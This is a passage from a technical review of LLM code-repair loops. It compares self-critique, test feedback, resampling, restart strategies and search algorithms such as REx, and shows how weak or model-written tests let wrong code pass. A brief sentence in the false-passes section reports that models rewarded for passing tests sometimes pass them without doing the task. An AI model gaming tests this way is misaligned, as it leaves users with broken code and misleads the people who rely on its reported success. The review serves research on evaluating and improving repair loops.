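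Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results for every model, and it helped the two larger models with complete results far more than the smallest one. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because results varied between runs even with identical prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the minimal prompt repaired 11 problems in two rounds in this comparison but 13 in the main experiment, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning falls from nine problems to seven if the main experiment is used as the baseline.

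The result may also matter less for newer models. Arimbur turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and the Llama models don't have one. A model that already reasons before it answers probably gains less from a prompt to do so.

### Criticism without running the code

A repair loop can ask a model to look for mistakes in the code instead of running it. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) offers the best comparison of the two methods, because both started from the same first attempts. It tested seven models on three Python benchmarks, giving 21 combinations. One round of Self-Debug, which uses test results, raised the pass rate in 16 combinations and left it unchanged in the other five. One round of Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code, raised the pass rate in four combinations and lowered it in 16, by up to 8.1 percentage points.

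Self-Refine lost correctness mostly by breaking programs that already worked. According to *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, this happens on LiveCodeBench when the critic reports a fault that does not exist and the model introduces a real bug while trying to fix it. Using a smaller model as the critic, which was meant to save money, raised the total cost because it led to too many rounds of revision.

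Self-criticism may have no effect with a stronger model. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 77% of 105 LiveCodeBench tasks both before and after criticising its own code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found self-correction works mainly with reliable feedback from outside the model.

One exception is *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer could read the problem and the draft but could not run any code.

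| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review (%) | Pass rate after review (%) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 13 |

Review helped when the first draft contained mistakes the reviewer could find. GPT-5.5 spent less than half as long on its drafts as Claude did, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that it checked them less thoroughly. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting that had kept the grading software from reading the code. Claude's drafts left little to fix, so a reviewer that rewrote them was more likely to make them worse. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed.

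Some of the faults that critics appear to invent may be real. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six current models to judge short Python and Java programs, explain any fault and propose a fix. The models rejected 16.0% of the programs that had passed a check of the benchmark's labels. Farrag then examined the disputed programs more closely and found real bugs in many of them, such as wrong results for very large numbers. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 5.9%.

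The models were also good at fixing real bugs. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93% of the time, even though they had not seen any test results. But when they proposed changes to programs in which Farrag had found no defect, 29% of the changed programs failed the tests or did not run. A critic's main weakness is therefore judging when to leave code alone. In a loop with tests, the model doesn't have to judge this, because the software ends the loop as soon as the code passes.

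Giving the reviewer a few test results is only a partial substitute. Farrag gave the models each program's results on the examples in its task description, and false rejections fell by 1.5 points. With corrected labels, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If the reviewer flags a possible fault in an unusual case, passing results on ordinary examples do little to rule it out.

### Local fixes and broad rewrites

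Even a successful repair may change far more code than necessary. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by inserting known bugs into working programs and comparing the model's changes with the smallest set of changes that would have been enough. It uses two measures besides the pass rate:

`precision = necessary changed lines / all changed lines`

`recall = bugs fixed / bugs inserted`

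Suppose a program contains two bugs, each on one line, and a model fixes both but changes ten lines. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The software checks whether the model fixed a particular bug by correcting all the other bugs, keeping the model's changes for that one and running the tests. The actual formula for precision is slightly more lenient, because it allows for correct fixes that need a few more lines than the original.

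The first part of the benchmark has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. All the models were told to change as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but their precision was 40% and 72% respectively. The benchmark excludes programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly, so precision on ordinary bugs is probably higher.

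Newer models also differ in precision. On a second set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar pass rates, 84% and 85%, but GPT-5.5 had a precision of 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. A high pass rate therefore does not require broad rewriting.

Without the instruction to make small changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Up to three further repair attempts raised pass rates, with or without test results, but precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision even though it could run the tests.

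When the models rewrote code, they rarely replaced the whole program. In a sample of repairs that passed the tests despite unnecessary changes, about 67% of those changes altered code that was already correct, 10% added redundant safety checks and 8% replaced the whole solution.

Unnecessary changes add review time and can make a repair fail. In 39% of the failed repairs in the study that contained some correct changes, the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new one. An error in a later round of a repair loop may therefore be unrelated to the first error.

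### Training models to repair code

Small models were bad at repair, so researchers first tried to improve it through special training. As Arimbur recounts, CYCLE (2024) trained models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters to revise their own code. LeDex (2024) did the same for Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using two kinds of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers to produce similar ones. For repair, an example can be a faulty program with its error message and a corrected version.

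The second kind, reinforcement learning, lets the model make its own attempts and rewards the good ones. RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), a 2024 method, does this using test results over several turns. In the simplest form of this training, the model writes a program, receives the test results and revises its code until it passes or runs out of turns. The final program earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then adjusts the model to make the choices from successful runs more likely.

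A common way to do this is to compare several runs on the same task. If two of eight runs succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below it. The adjustment applies to the whole run, including the first attempt and every revision, so a model can earn more reward by repairing its code better or by making fewer mistakes in the first attempt. If it mainly makes fewer mistakes in the first attempt, the repair gain can shrink even though the model has improved.

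*ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on the full sequence of writing, reviewing and correcting a program, to teach them to correct themselves without outside feedback. The trained model learned to write a correct solution at the first attempt, which left little to revise. The models in the study ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned faster.

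Newer models can use error messages without such training, but they still lack precision. A reward that depends only on passing the tests is the same for a two-line fix and a forty-line rewrite. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* therefore suggests using its measures as a training reward. Such a reward would have to allow for programs whose basic method is wrong, for which a broad rewrite is the right repair.

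## Is it better to keep repairing or to start again?

After a failed repair round, a loop can either send the new error back to the model or start again by asking for a new program. The first repair round is usually a good use of tokens for all but the smallest models. After that, a new program is often as good a choice as another repair, especially when the model is weak. Stronger models make better use of error messages, but some of the evidence in favour of repair overstates the resources needed to generate a new program.

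### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to the decline in repairs from round to round. They gave 18 models up to six attempts at each HumanEval problem: a first attempt and five repair rounds. The appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* defines the effectiveness of an attempt as the number of problems it solves divided by the number still unsolved before it. The curve is

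`E(t) = E_0 e^(-λt)`

where t is the number of repair rounds, E_0 is the effectiveness of the first attempt (its ordinary pass rate) and λ is the decay rate. The number of rounds after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is then

`t_θ = ln(100 / (100 - θ)) / λ`

For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, λ is 0.763. Effectiveness falls by half after ln(2)/0.763, or about 0.9 rounds, and by 80% after ln(5)/0.763, or about 2.1 rounds. Adnan and Kuhn round these up to thresholds of 1 and 3 rounds.

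The curve describes Gemma's results well. The model solved 59.1% of the problems at the first attempt. The formula predicts that it will then repair about 28% of the remaining problems in round 1, 13% in round 2 and 6% in round 3. By round 5, the predicted pass rate is about 77%, and the measured rate was 76.2%. The fit was similarly close for 12 other models and poor for three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly everything within two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve.

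What λ measures is less clear. On the first attempt, the model writes programs for all the problems, but afterwards it repairs only those it got wrong, so much of the drop in the curve can reflect the change of task. A model that solves few problems at first also can't drop much further. Llama 2 7B had the lowest decay rate, 0.12 (with a poor fit), but it solved only 3.7% of the problems at first and 11% by the end. Adnan and Kuhn therefore advise reading λ together with E_0.

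The article also gives two different rates for some models. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, λ is 0.330 in the text and 0.474 in the table, which moves the 80% point from 4.9 rounds to 3.4. The differences are smaller for Codestral and the two Phi-4 models.

### A decline without any loss of ability

Adnan and Kuhn write that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts, and repeat the claim in the journal version, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*. But the share of successful repairs can fall even if the model's debugging ability doesn't change.

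Suppose 100 first attempts fail. For 50 of them, the model has a 60% chance of repairing each one in any round. It can never repair the other 50.

| Round | Unsolved before the round | Of these, repairable | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 12 | 17% |
| 3 | 58 | 8 | 4.8 | 8% |

A repairable program has the same 60% chance of being repaired in every round. The share of remaining programs repaired in each round falls because more and more of those left are unrepairable. This selection effect produces a curve much like Adnan and Kuhn's.

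Real failures tend to fall into two such groups. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) took 40 faulty programs by GPT-4, had the model explain each bug twice, and then had it attempt 25 repairs for each explanation. A count of their results shows that 41 of the 80 explanations led to no successful repair, 23 led to at least 23 successes out of 25, and only 16 fell in between.

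However, whether a program is "hopeless" can depend on how its fault is explained. For four of the programs, one explanation led to at least 24 successful repairs and the other to none. Explanations by human programmers, most of them graduate students, raised the overall success rate from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80.

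### Anchoring and cycling

A loop can also repair less because the failed code in the prompt holds the model back. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, calls this anchoring: the model makes small edits to its old program when it needs a different approach. Verma tested it on 378 MBPP problems with extra tests, using three small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model had up to eight retries per problem and stopped as soon as a program passed. The retries took four forms:

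- resampling, with only the original task in the prompt
- the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong
- the failed program and the actual test output
- the failed program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure first

The table gives the final pass rate in percent, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

| Retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
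| Resampling | 74.9 (63,000) | 77.8 (76,000) | 82.0 (49,000) |
| Bare notice | 68.8 (90,000) | 70.9 (89,000) | 80.2 (59,000) |
| Test output | 68.8 (129,000) | 73.5 (84,000) | 81.0 (55,000) |
| Diagnosis first | 68.8 (345,000) | 74.3 (284,000) | 82.8 (122,000) |

The two smaller models did best when they were not shown their failures. For the 7B model, resampling and diagnosis did not differ significantly, but diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens. Test output did not help significantly more than a bare notice of failure at any model size, even though the output included inputs from the tests used for grading.

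Verma also found that when the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were more than 95% identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% with resampling. Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no significant difference, so prompt length does not explain the harm from including the failed program.

Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which passed only 20% of the problems at first, lost 13.8 points when it was shown its failed program along with the bare notice. The 7B Qwen model, which passed 71% at first, lost 1.9 points. Across six set-ups, the initial pass rate and the loss from anchoring were closely correlated, though Verma warns against treating six data points as a law.

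The gains from retrying also tapered off in every condition, including resampling. When resampling, the model isn't shown its failed attempts, so it cannot anchor on them. The decline in that condition is therefore consistent with the selection effect.

In cycling, unlike in anchoring, the model changes its code but replaces one fault with another, as Llama 4 Maverick did in the run that ended in a timeout. However, a recurring error does not prove that the model is stuck. Arimbur describes a run in which Llama 4 Scout produced a type error (an operation on the wrong kind of value), then a wrong result, then another type error, and then a correct program. On another problem, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong results in a row before solving it.

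These causes call for different responses. If the model cannot solve the task at all, neither repairs nor new attempts will help. If it is anchored on a bad approach, removing the failed code from the prompt should help. Giving the model a record of earlier attempts, which could in principle prevent cycling, did not help in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*. The shape of the decline does not show which cause is at work, so finding out requires comparing repairs with new samples at the same budget.

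### Repair and resampling at the same budget

Olausson and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of this kind. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a collection of Python problems from coding sites at three levels of difficulty. For each task they generated several first attempts, then one or more repairs of each failure. They counted each repair, with its explanation, as one sample, so ten first attempts with one repair each counted the same as 20 independent programs.

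With that budget, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times as high as with 20 independent programs. Two first attempts with ten repairs each, a total of 22 samples, had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. Across all the models, extra first attempts helped more than extra repairs of the same program. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

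The best relative gains over resampling were about 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. In many other settings, especially with small budgets, repair had no advantage. Sample counts don't reflect the length of the explanations, so the researchers repeated the comparison using the number of tokens the models wrote, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the software ran one call at a time and stopped at the first correct program. None of these counts include the tokens the model reads, so they leave out some of the computing that a repair prompt requires.

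It is hard to predict whether repair or resampling will work better, partly because both succeed on the same kinds of task. GPT-4 repaired 29% of its failures on introductory APPS problems and about 9% on the two harder levels, but new samples are also more likely to pass on the easier problems. The choice depends on each method's chance of success per token on tasks that have already failed, which a benchmark's average pass rate does not measure.

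Better explanations of why code failed favour repair over starting again. Code Llama repaired 9% of its HumanEval failures with its own explanations and 39% with GPT-4's. When a stronger model's explanations replaced a weaker model's, repair beat resampling at every budget, though the budgets counted a call to the stronger model the same as any other.

### Counting only the samples that were needed

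Arimbur repeated the comparison with newer models and found results more favourable to repair. Repair always used fewer tokens than independent sampling, and it solved at least as many problems for all but the smallest model. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with 112,000 tokens of repair, compared with 90.9% for five independent samples per problem, which used 231,000 tokens.

However, the token counts are not comparable, because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while Arimbur drew all five samples for every problem, 820 in total, even when the first was correct. A user with tests could also check each sample and stop at the first one that passes.

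The published averages allow a rough estimate of the tokens needed if sampling stops at the first pass. The 820 samples averaged about 282 tokens each. All 164 problems need a first sample. If samples pass about as often as the first attempts in the main experiment, 28 problems need a second. Fifteen problems were still unsolved after five samples, so the third, fourth and fifth rounds each need between 15 and 28 samples. That makes 237 to 276 samples in total, or roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tokens.

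The last column of the next table applies the same estimate to all four models. The other figures are Arimbur's.

| Model | Repair: pass rate (%) | Repair: tokens | Resampling: pass rate (%) | All five samples: tokens | Stopping at first pass: tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 | 85,000–100,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
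| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 | 85,000–100,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 | 60,000–65,000 |

The estimates may be somewhat low, because problems that need several samples probably have longer solutions and random sampling may make the first program less reliable. Even so, resampling would probably use fewer tokens than repair for all four models. It would solve five more problems with about half the tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same number with fewer tokens for Qwen3.

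Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair than with resampling, and Scout solved six more. But resampling would save the 70B model tokens, which would be enough for about eight to ten more samples on each of the 15 unsolved problems. Nobody has tested whether those extra samples would close the gap.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, further complicates the comparison. Arimbur set it to 0 for repair and 0.8 for resampling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more varied output. Verma avoided both problems by using the same temperature for all retries and stopping every run at the first pass.

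Other experiments suggest that repair works better than independent tries when the model is strong, like Sonnet 4.6, which Yen and colleagues tested, or when the feedback is informative, like the recordings of running programs that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o.

### Fresh starts within a loop

A loop can combine the two strategies by repairing for a while and then clearing the history. Adnan and Kuhn tested such fresh starts on nine models, keeping the limit of six attempts per problem. Using the decay formula, they cleared the history when effectiveness had fallen by an estimated 50% or, in a second run, 80%.

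Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from a fresh start. Its pass rate was 72.6% with continuous repair, 82.3% with the earlier fresh start and 81.7% with the later one. With the earlier start, Mistral's small instruction-tuned model rose from 54.3% to 62.8%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B from 84.1% to 92.1%. The stronger models gained up to about 3 points. All nine models improved with at least one of the two timings, but Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier start than with continuous repair.

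Fresh starts reduced token use in the two cases that the article reports, from about 108,000 to 89,000 tokens for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from about 97,000 to 94,000 for Codestral. Clearing the history makes the next prompt shorter.

These results support restarting, but they don't show that the formula gives the right moment to restart. Adnan and Kuhn did not test restarts at fixed or random points, or six independent samples. In Arimbur's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B did better with five independent samples than with repair. Much of the gain from restarting may therefore come from writing new programs rather than from the timing of the restart.

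Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) address the question more directly in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*. They used a model to translate 50 C files into Rust, 30 of them from car software. Their system compiles the Rust code, checks it for common mistakes, and then runs both versions on random inputs to look for differences in behaviour. It sends any errors back to the model.

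The researchers varied both the number of feedback rounds and the number of complete runs, each starting again from the C file. With five runs of GPT-4o mini, the chance of at least one successful translation was 69% without feedback, 78% with up to one feedback round and 79% with up to four. Most of the early failures were compiler errors, and the first feedback round fixed most of those.

Weiss and colleagues then plotted the success rate against the number of tokens generated. One feedback round justified the tokens it used in every case, but after that, a new run was often a better use of tokens. The result also roughly holds for two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini. These models used more tokens on the first attempt and succeeded more often, but the first feedback round still brought by far the largest improvement. GPT-4o mini used the most tokens of the three overall because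 it needed more repairs.

Starting again also has limits. Microsoft's Phi-4 stopped improving after about ten runs, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were still translating more files after 20. Switching models added little. The best model translated 44 of the 50 files in at least one run, and all three together translated 46.

### Choosing which program to repair

A fixed rule for restarting doesn't account for how promising the current program is. A program that passes nine out of ten tests may be more worth repairing than one that passes none. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an algorithm called REx that decides before every model call whether to keep repairing or start again.

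REx treats each program as a slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out, where a payout is a repair that passes all the tests. It chooses between them by Thompson sampling, a method that tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best one. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Begin with a list that contains only an empty program. "Repairing" the empty program means writing a new one from the task description.
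2. For each program on the list, draw a random number from the distribution `Beta(1 + C*h, 1 + C*(1-h) + N)`. Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C sets how much weight h gets.
3. Ask the model to repair the program with the highest number, and test the result.
4. If the new program passes, stop. Otherwise add 1 to N for the program just repaired, put the new program on the list and return to step 2.

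A Beta distribution represents a belief about an unknown probability. Its mean is the first of its two parameters divided by their sum, and it narrows as the parameters grow. If C is 20 and the first attempt passes 8 of 10 tests, that attempt's distribution is Beta(17, 5), with a mean of 0.77. The empty program has no test score, so its distribution depends only on its failures. After one failure it is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33 and a wide spread.

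In a draw between these two, REx picks the empty program about 6% of the time, so it usually repairs the first attempt. After ten failed repairs, the first attempt's distribution has shifted to Beta(17, 15), with a mean of 0.53, and REx picks the empty program about 23% of the time. In practice, the ten new programs would also be in the draw. Repeated failures therefore make a fresh start gradually more likely but never rule out another repair.

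With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best alternative on the hardest APPS problems, and between a fifth and a half as many on a set of software verification tasks. It saved no calls on introductory APPS problems. It usually solved only modestly more problems in the end. Tang and colleagues also found that the best number of first attempts varied between tasks, so a plan that fixes this number in advance cannot suit them all. They counted model calls rather than tokens. REx also needs several tests per task, because a single pass or fail gives it no partial score.

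*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that an ordinary repair loop already approximates Thompson sampling. Training data for code include many histories of failed attempts followed by a working solution, so a model trained on them should choose its next program roughly according to how likely that program is to be right, given the failures so far. The experiments support this only indirectly, by showing that the programs stayed varied from round to round. Verma's small models often returned nearly the same program, which does not fit this explanation.

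One argument for continuing to repair is that some programs need several successive changes, and a fresh start throws away partial progress. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They started from about 45,000 programs for difficult Python problems and had models propose up to three changes to each failed program, then up to three changes to each result, and so on for four steps. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 27% of the starting programs in one step. Another 45% needed two to four steps, and 27.5% had no fix among up to 120 revisions. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed 54% in one step and found no fix for 8%.

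Sharony and colleagues then replayed different search strategies on 5,001 of the Qwen3-Coder-30B trees, all of which contained a fix. The table shows how much computation each strategy needed, on average, to find one.

| Strategy | Revisions tested | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.5 | 15,000 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 | 18,100 |
| REx | 14.9 | 17,000 |
| Random choice | 16.5 | 19,000 |
| Depth-first (keep repairing the newest program) | 17.0 | 17,200 |
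| Breadth-first (try all changes to older programs first) | 17.1 | 22,400 |

AB-MCTS, like REx, uses test scores and past results to choose between continuing a repair and trying alternatives. In CodeTriage, the researchers' own method, a small model (0.6 billion parameters) uses the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed change to estimate how many more steps a fix would take. The software then tries the most promising change from anywhere in the tree.

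REx tested about 10% fewer revisions than random choice did, but used only 1% fewer output tokens than a plain loop that kept repairing the newest program. Always choosing the program that passed the most tests was no better than choosing at random. The number of passed tests is evidently a weak guide to how close a program is to correct, since one bug can cause many tests to fail and several bugs together may cause only one to fail. This comparison leaves out part of REx's advantage because every search began with a given program and no strategy could write a new one from scratch.

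The choice of strategy matters less with better models. Sharony and colleagues tested CodeTriage with 11 other models, without retraining it, and allowed up to 36 revisions per program. Averaged over all revision limits up to 36, CodeTriage's success rate was 2.1 percentage points above the best alternative for Devstral Small 2, the weakest model, and 0.01 points above it for GLM-5.2, the strongest. On average, the first revision fixed 49% of the programs under every strategy. After 16 revisions, CodeTriage had fixed 84.8% and REx 83.8%.

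Such searches can also help train models. *From Search to Policy*, a 2026 conference paper, uses Thompson sampling to generate varied repair attempts for reinforcement learning, then drops the search once the model is trained, so using the model requires no extra calls. This raised first-attempt pass rates by up to 4.4 points over a standard training method.

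## Does passing the tests mean that the code is correct?

No, a program can pass its tests and still return wrong results for other inputs. Researchers who ran further tests on passing programs have rejected up to a fifth of them. Tests can also be wrong, in which case a repair loop uses its retries trying to fix a bug that does not exist.

### Guiding the loop and grading the result

Tests can guide a repair loop and grade its final code. If the same tests do both, every program that passes them in the loop also gets a perfect grade, even if it is incorrect.

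In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks. They argue that once a test result has influenced the code, the test is no longer independent evidence that the code is correct. The test is still worth running, for example to catch later changes that break the code, but only tests kept back until the end can show how the program performs on cases the loop did not check.

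The function below should return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. It is based on a faulty ChatGPT solution to a HumanEval problem, reported in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))

# Visible tests
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
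assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]

# Hidden test
assert common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == [1, 6, 8]
```

The function sorts the shared elements correctly, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set and back, and a Python set does not keep its elements in order. The standard version of Python happens to return whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order when they are in a set, so all three visible tests pass. The hidden test includes an 8, and the function returns 8, 1, 6. A loop with only the visible tests would stop after the first attempt and report success.

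### False passes over repeated tries

A wrong program that passes the tests is a false pass, and every extra try is another chance to produce one. Suppose that 5% of wrong programs pass the visible tests by luck, and that a model makes five independent wrong tries at a task. The chance that at least one of them passes is

`1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 = 0.23`

or 23%. With ten tries it is 40%.

False passes can also make repair appear to work when it fixes nothing. Suppose a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks at the first attempt and can never solve the other 40. If each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests, about 2 of the 40 pass at the first attempt, and the measured pass rate is 62%. After five attempts, about 9 of the 40 have a passing program, and the measured rate is 69%. Only about 3% of the first-attempt passes are false, but all the passes that make up the 7-point gain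 are, because the only tasks still in the loop are ones the model cannot solve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) identifies false passes as a limit on drawing new programs until one passes.

Real retries are not independent, so the 23% is only an illustration. A model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. If all five tries contain the same mistake, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a false pass stays near 5%.

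Different systems can also make the same mistake. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench task in which the code must give a database password to another program as text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches (proposed code changes) from leading coding agents left out the conversion but still passed, because the test only used a password that was already text.

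Test feedback can raise the risk that code passes the tests but is wrong, because a model that has seen a test's expected value may fit the code to that one case. Models rewarded during training for passing tests sometimes pass them without doing the task.

### Tests written by the model

Outside benchmarks, a new task rarely comes with tests, so in many repair loops the model writes them. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* compares repair using the two kinds of tests. Four models went through two repair rounds, once with the benchmark's tests and once with about ten tests per problem that the model wrote from the task description. After each failure, the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output. The table shows pass rates on HumanEval in percent.

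| Model | First attempt | Two rounds, benchmark's tests | Two rounds, model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 84.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

All four models did worse after repair than before it when they relied on their own tests. About 89% of the expected outputs in Sonnet's tests were right, but only 57% of its test sets contained no mistakes, and one wrong test is enough to send a correct program back for repair. On an easy benchmark, most first attempts are correct, so many of the failures come from wrong tests. The model then has to recognise that the test is wrong and leave the program unchanged.

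Less detailed feedback did less harm. Sonnet's pass rate fell to 87.2% with detailed feedback but only to 93.3% when it was told just that its program had failed, presumably because this message left out the wrong expected values. On LiveCodeBench, where more of the first attempts really are wrong, the same minimal feedback raised GPT-4o's pass rate by 3.1 points but didn't help the other three models.

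A test written by a model can also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes tests that fail on the original faulty program, pass on the model's repair and fail on the developer's correct repair. A loop that uses such a test counts the model's repair as a success.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often false passes occur in real codebases, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one model-written test for each. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A repair loop then worked on the other 220 tasks for up to 15 rounds each. It produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Of the remaining eight patches, one had already been correct before the loop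 changed it. The loop also broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five tasks. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 13 of 22 new passes failing the hidden tests.

In one of these tasks, the admin pages of a web framework had to display stored data as JSON. The first patch failed the model-written test, and the repaired patch passed it by calling Python's standard conversion function. But for data that cannot be converted to JSON, the new code showed an empty placeholder, while the hidden test required the data itself.

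The rise from 22% false passes among first attempts to 64% among repaired patches probably overstates the harm done by the loop. The loop ran only on tasks where the patch and the test already disagreed, and these are probably harder or have worse tests. Still, hiding the test from the model hardly helped. When Sonnet was told only that its patch had failed, 8 of the 14 patches that eventually passed were wrong.

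Better tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the benchmark's tests for the issue itself, 223 of Sonnet's patches passed them, but 13 of these broke something else in the codebase.

### Tests copied from the code's behaviour

Some tools generate tests by running the code and recording what it returns. If such a tool called the faulty `common` function with the list 6, 8, 1 twice, it would write this test:

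```python
assert common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == [8, 1, 6]
```

The faulty function passes this test and a corrected version fails it, because the expected value came from the faulty code. Such a test can only show whether the behaviour has changed. A test can show that the behaviour is wrong only if its expected value comes from somewhere else, such as the task description, a person or a trusted reference program. This is why EvoSuite's tests added nothing in the Java experiment by Ravi and colleagues.

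Such tests are useful for protecting functions that already work. Wu and colleagues report that UnsatGuided, an older repair tool that added generated tests to its search, reduced damage to existing functions in 16 of the 19 relevant cases. It improved incomplete repairs in only two cases and made them worse in two others.

### What stricter tests did to benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues ran the first large check of this kind in 2023 with a tool called EvalPlus. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs, and software altered these to produce many more. A carefully checked reference solution supplied the expected outputs. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

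GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the stricter tests, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the stricter ones. Eighteen of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also defective. One of them, a function for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999.

The tests in SWE-bench come from real software projects, but they have similar gaps. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, and the benchmark runs only the test files that this fix changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the projects' tests on 877 passing patches from three tools, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

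Wang and colleagues then had a model search for inputs on which a passing patch and the human fix behaved differently. It found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. The task description may allow both results, so a difference is not always a mistake. The researchers examined 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 unclear. They estimate that false passes raised the three tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

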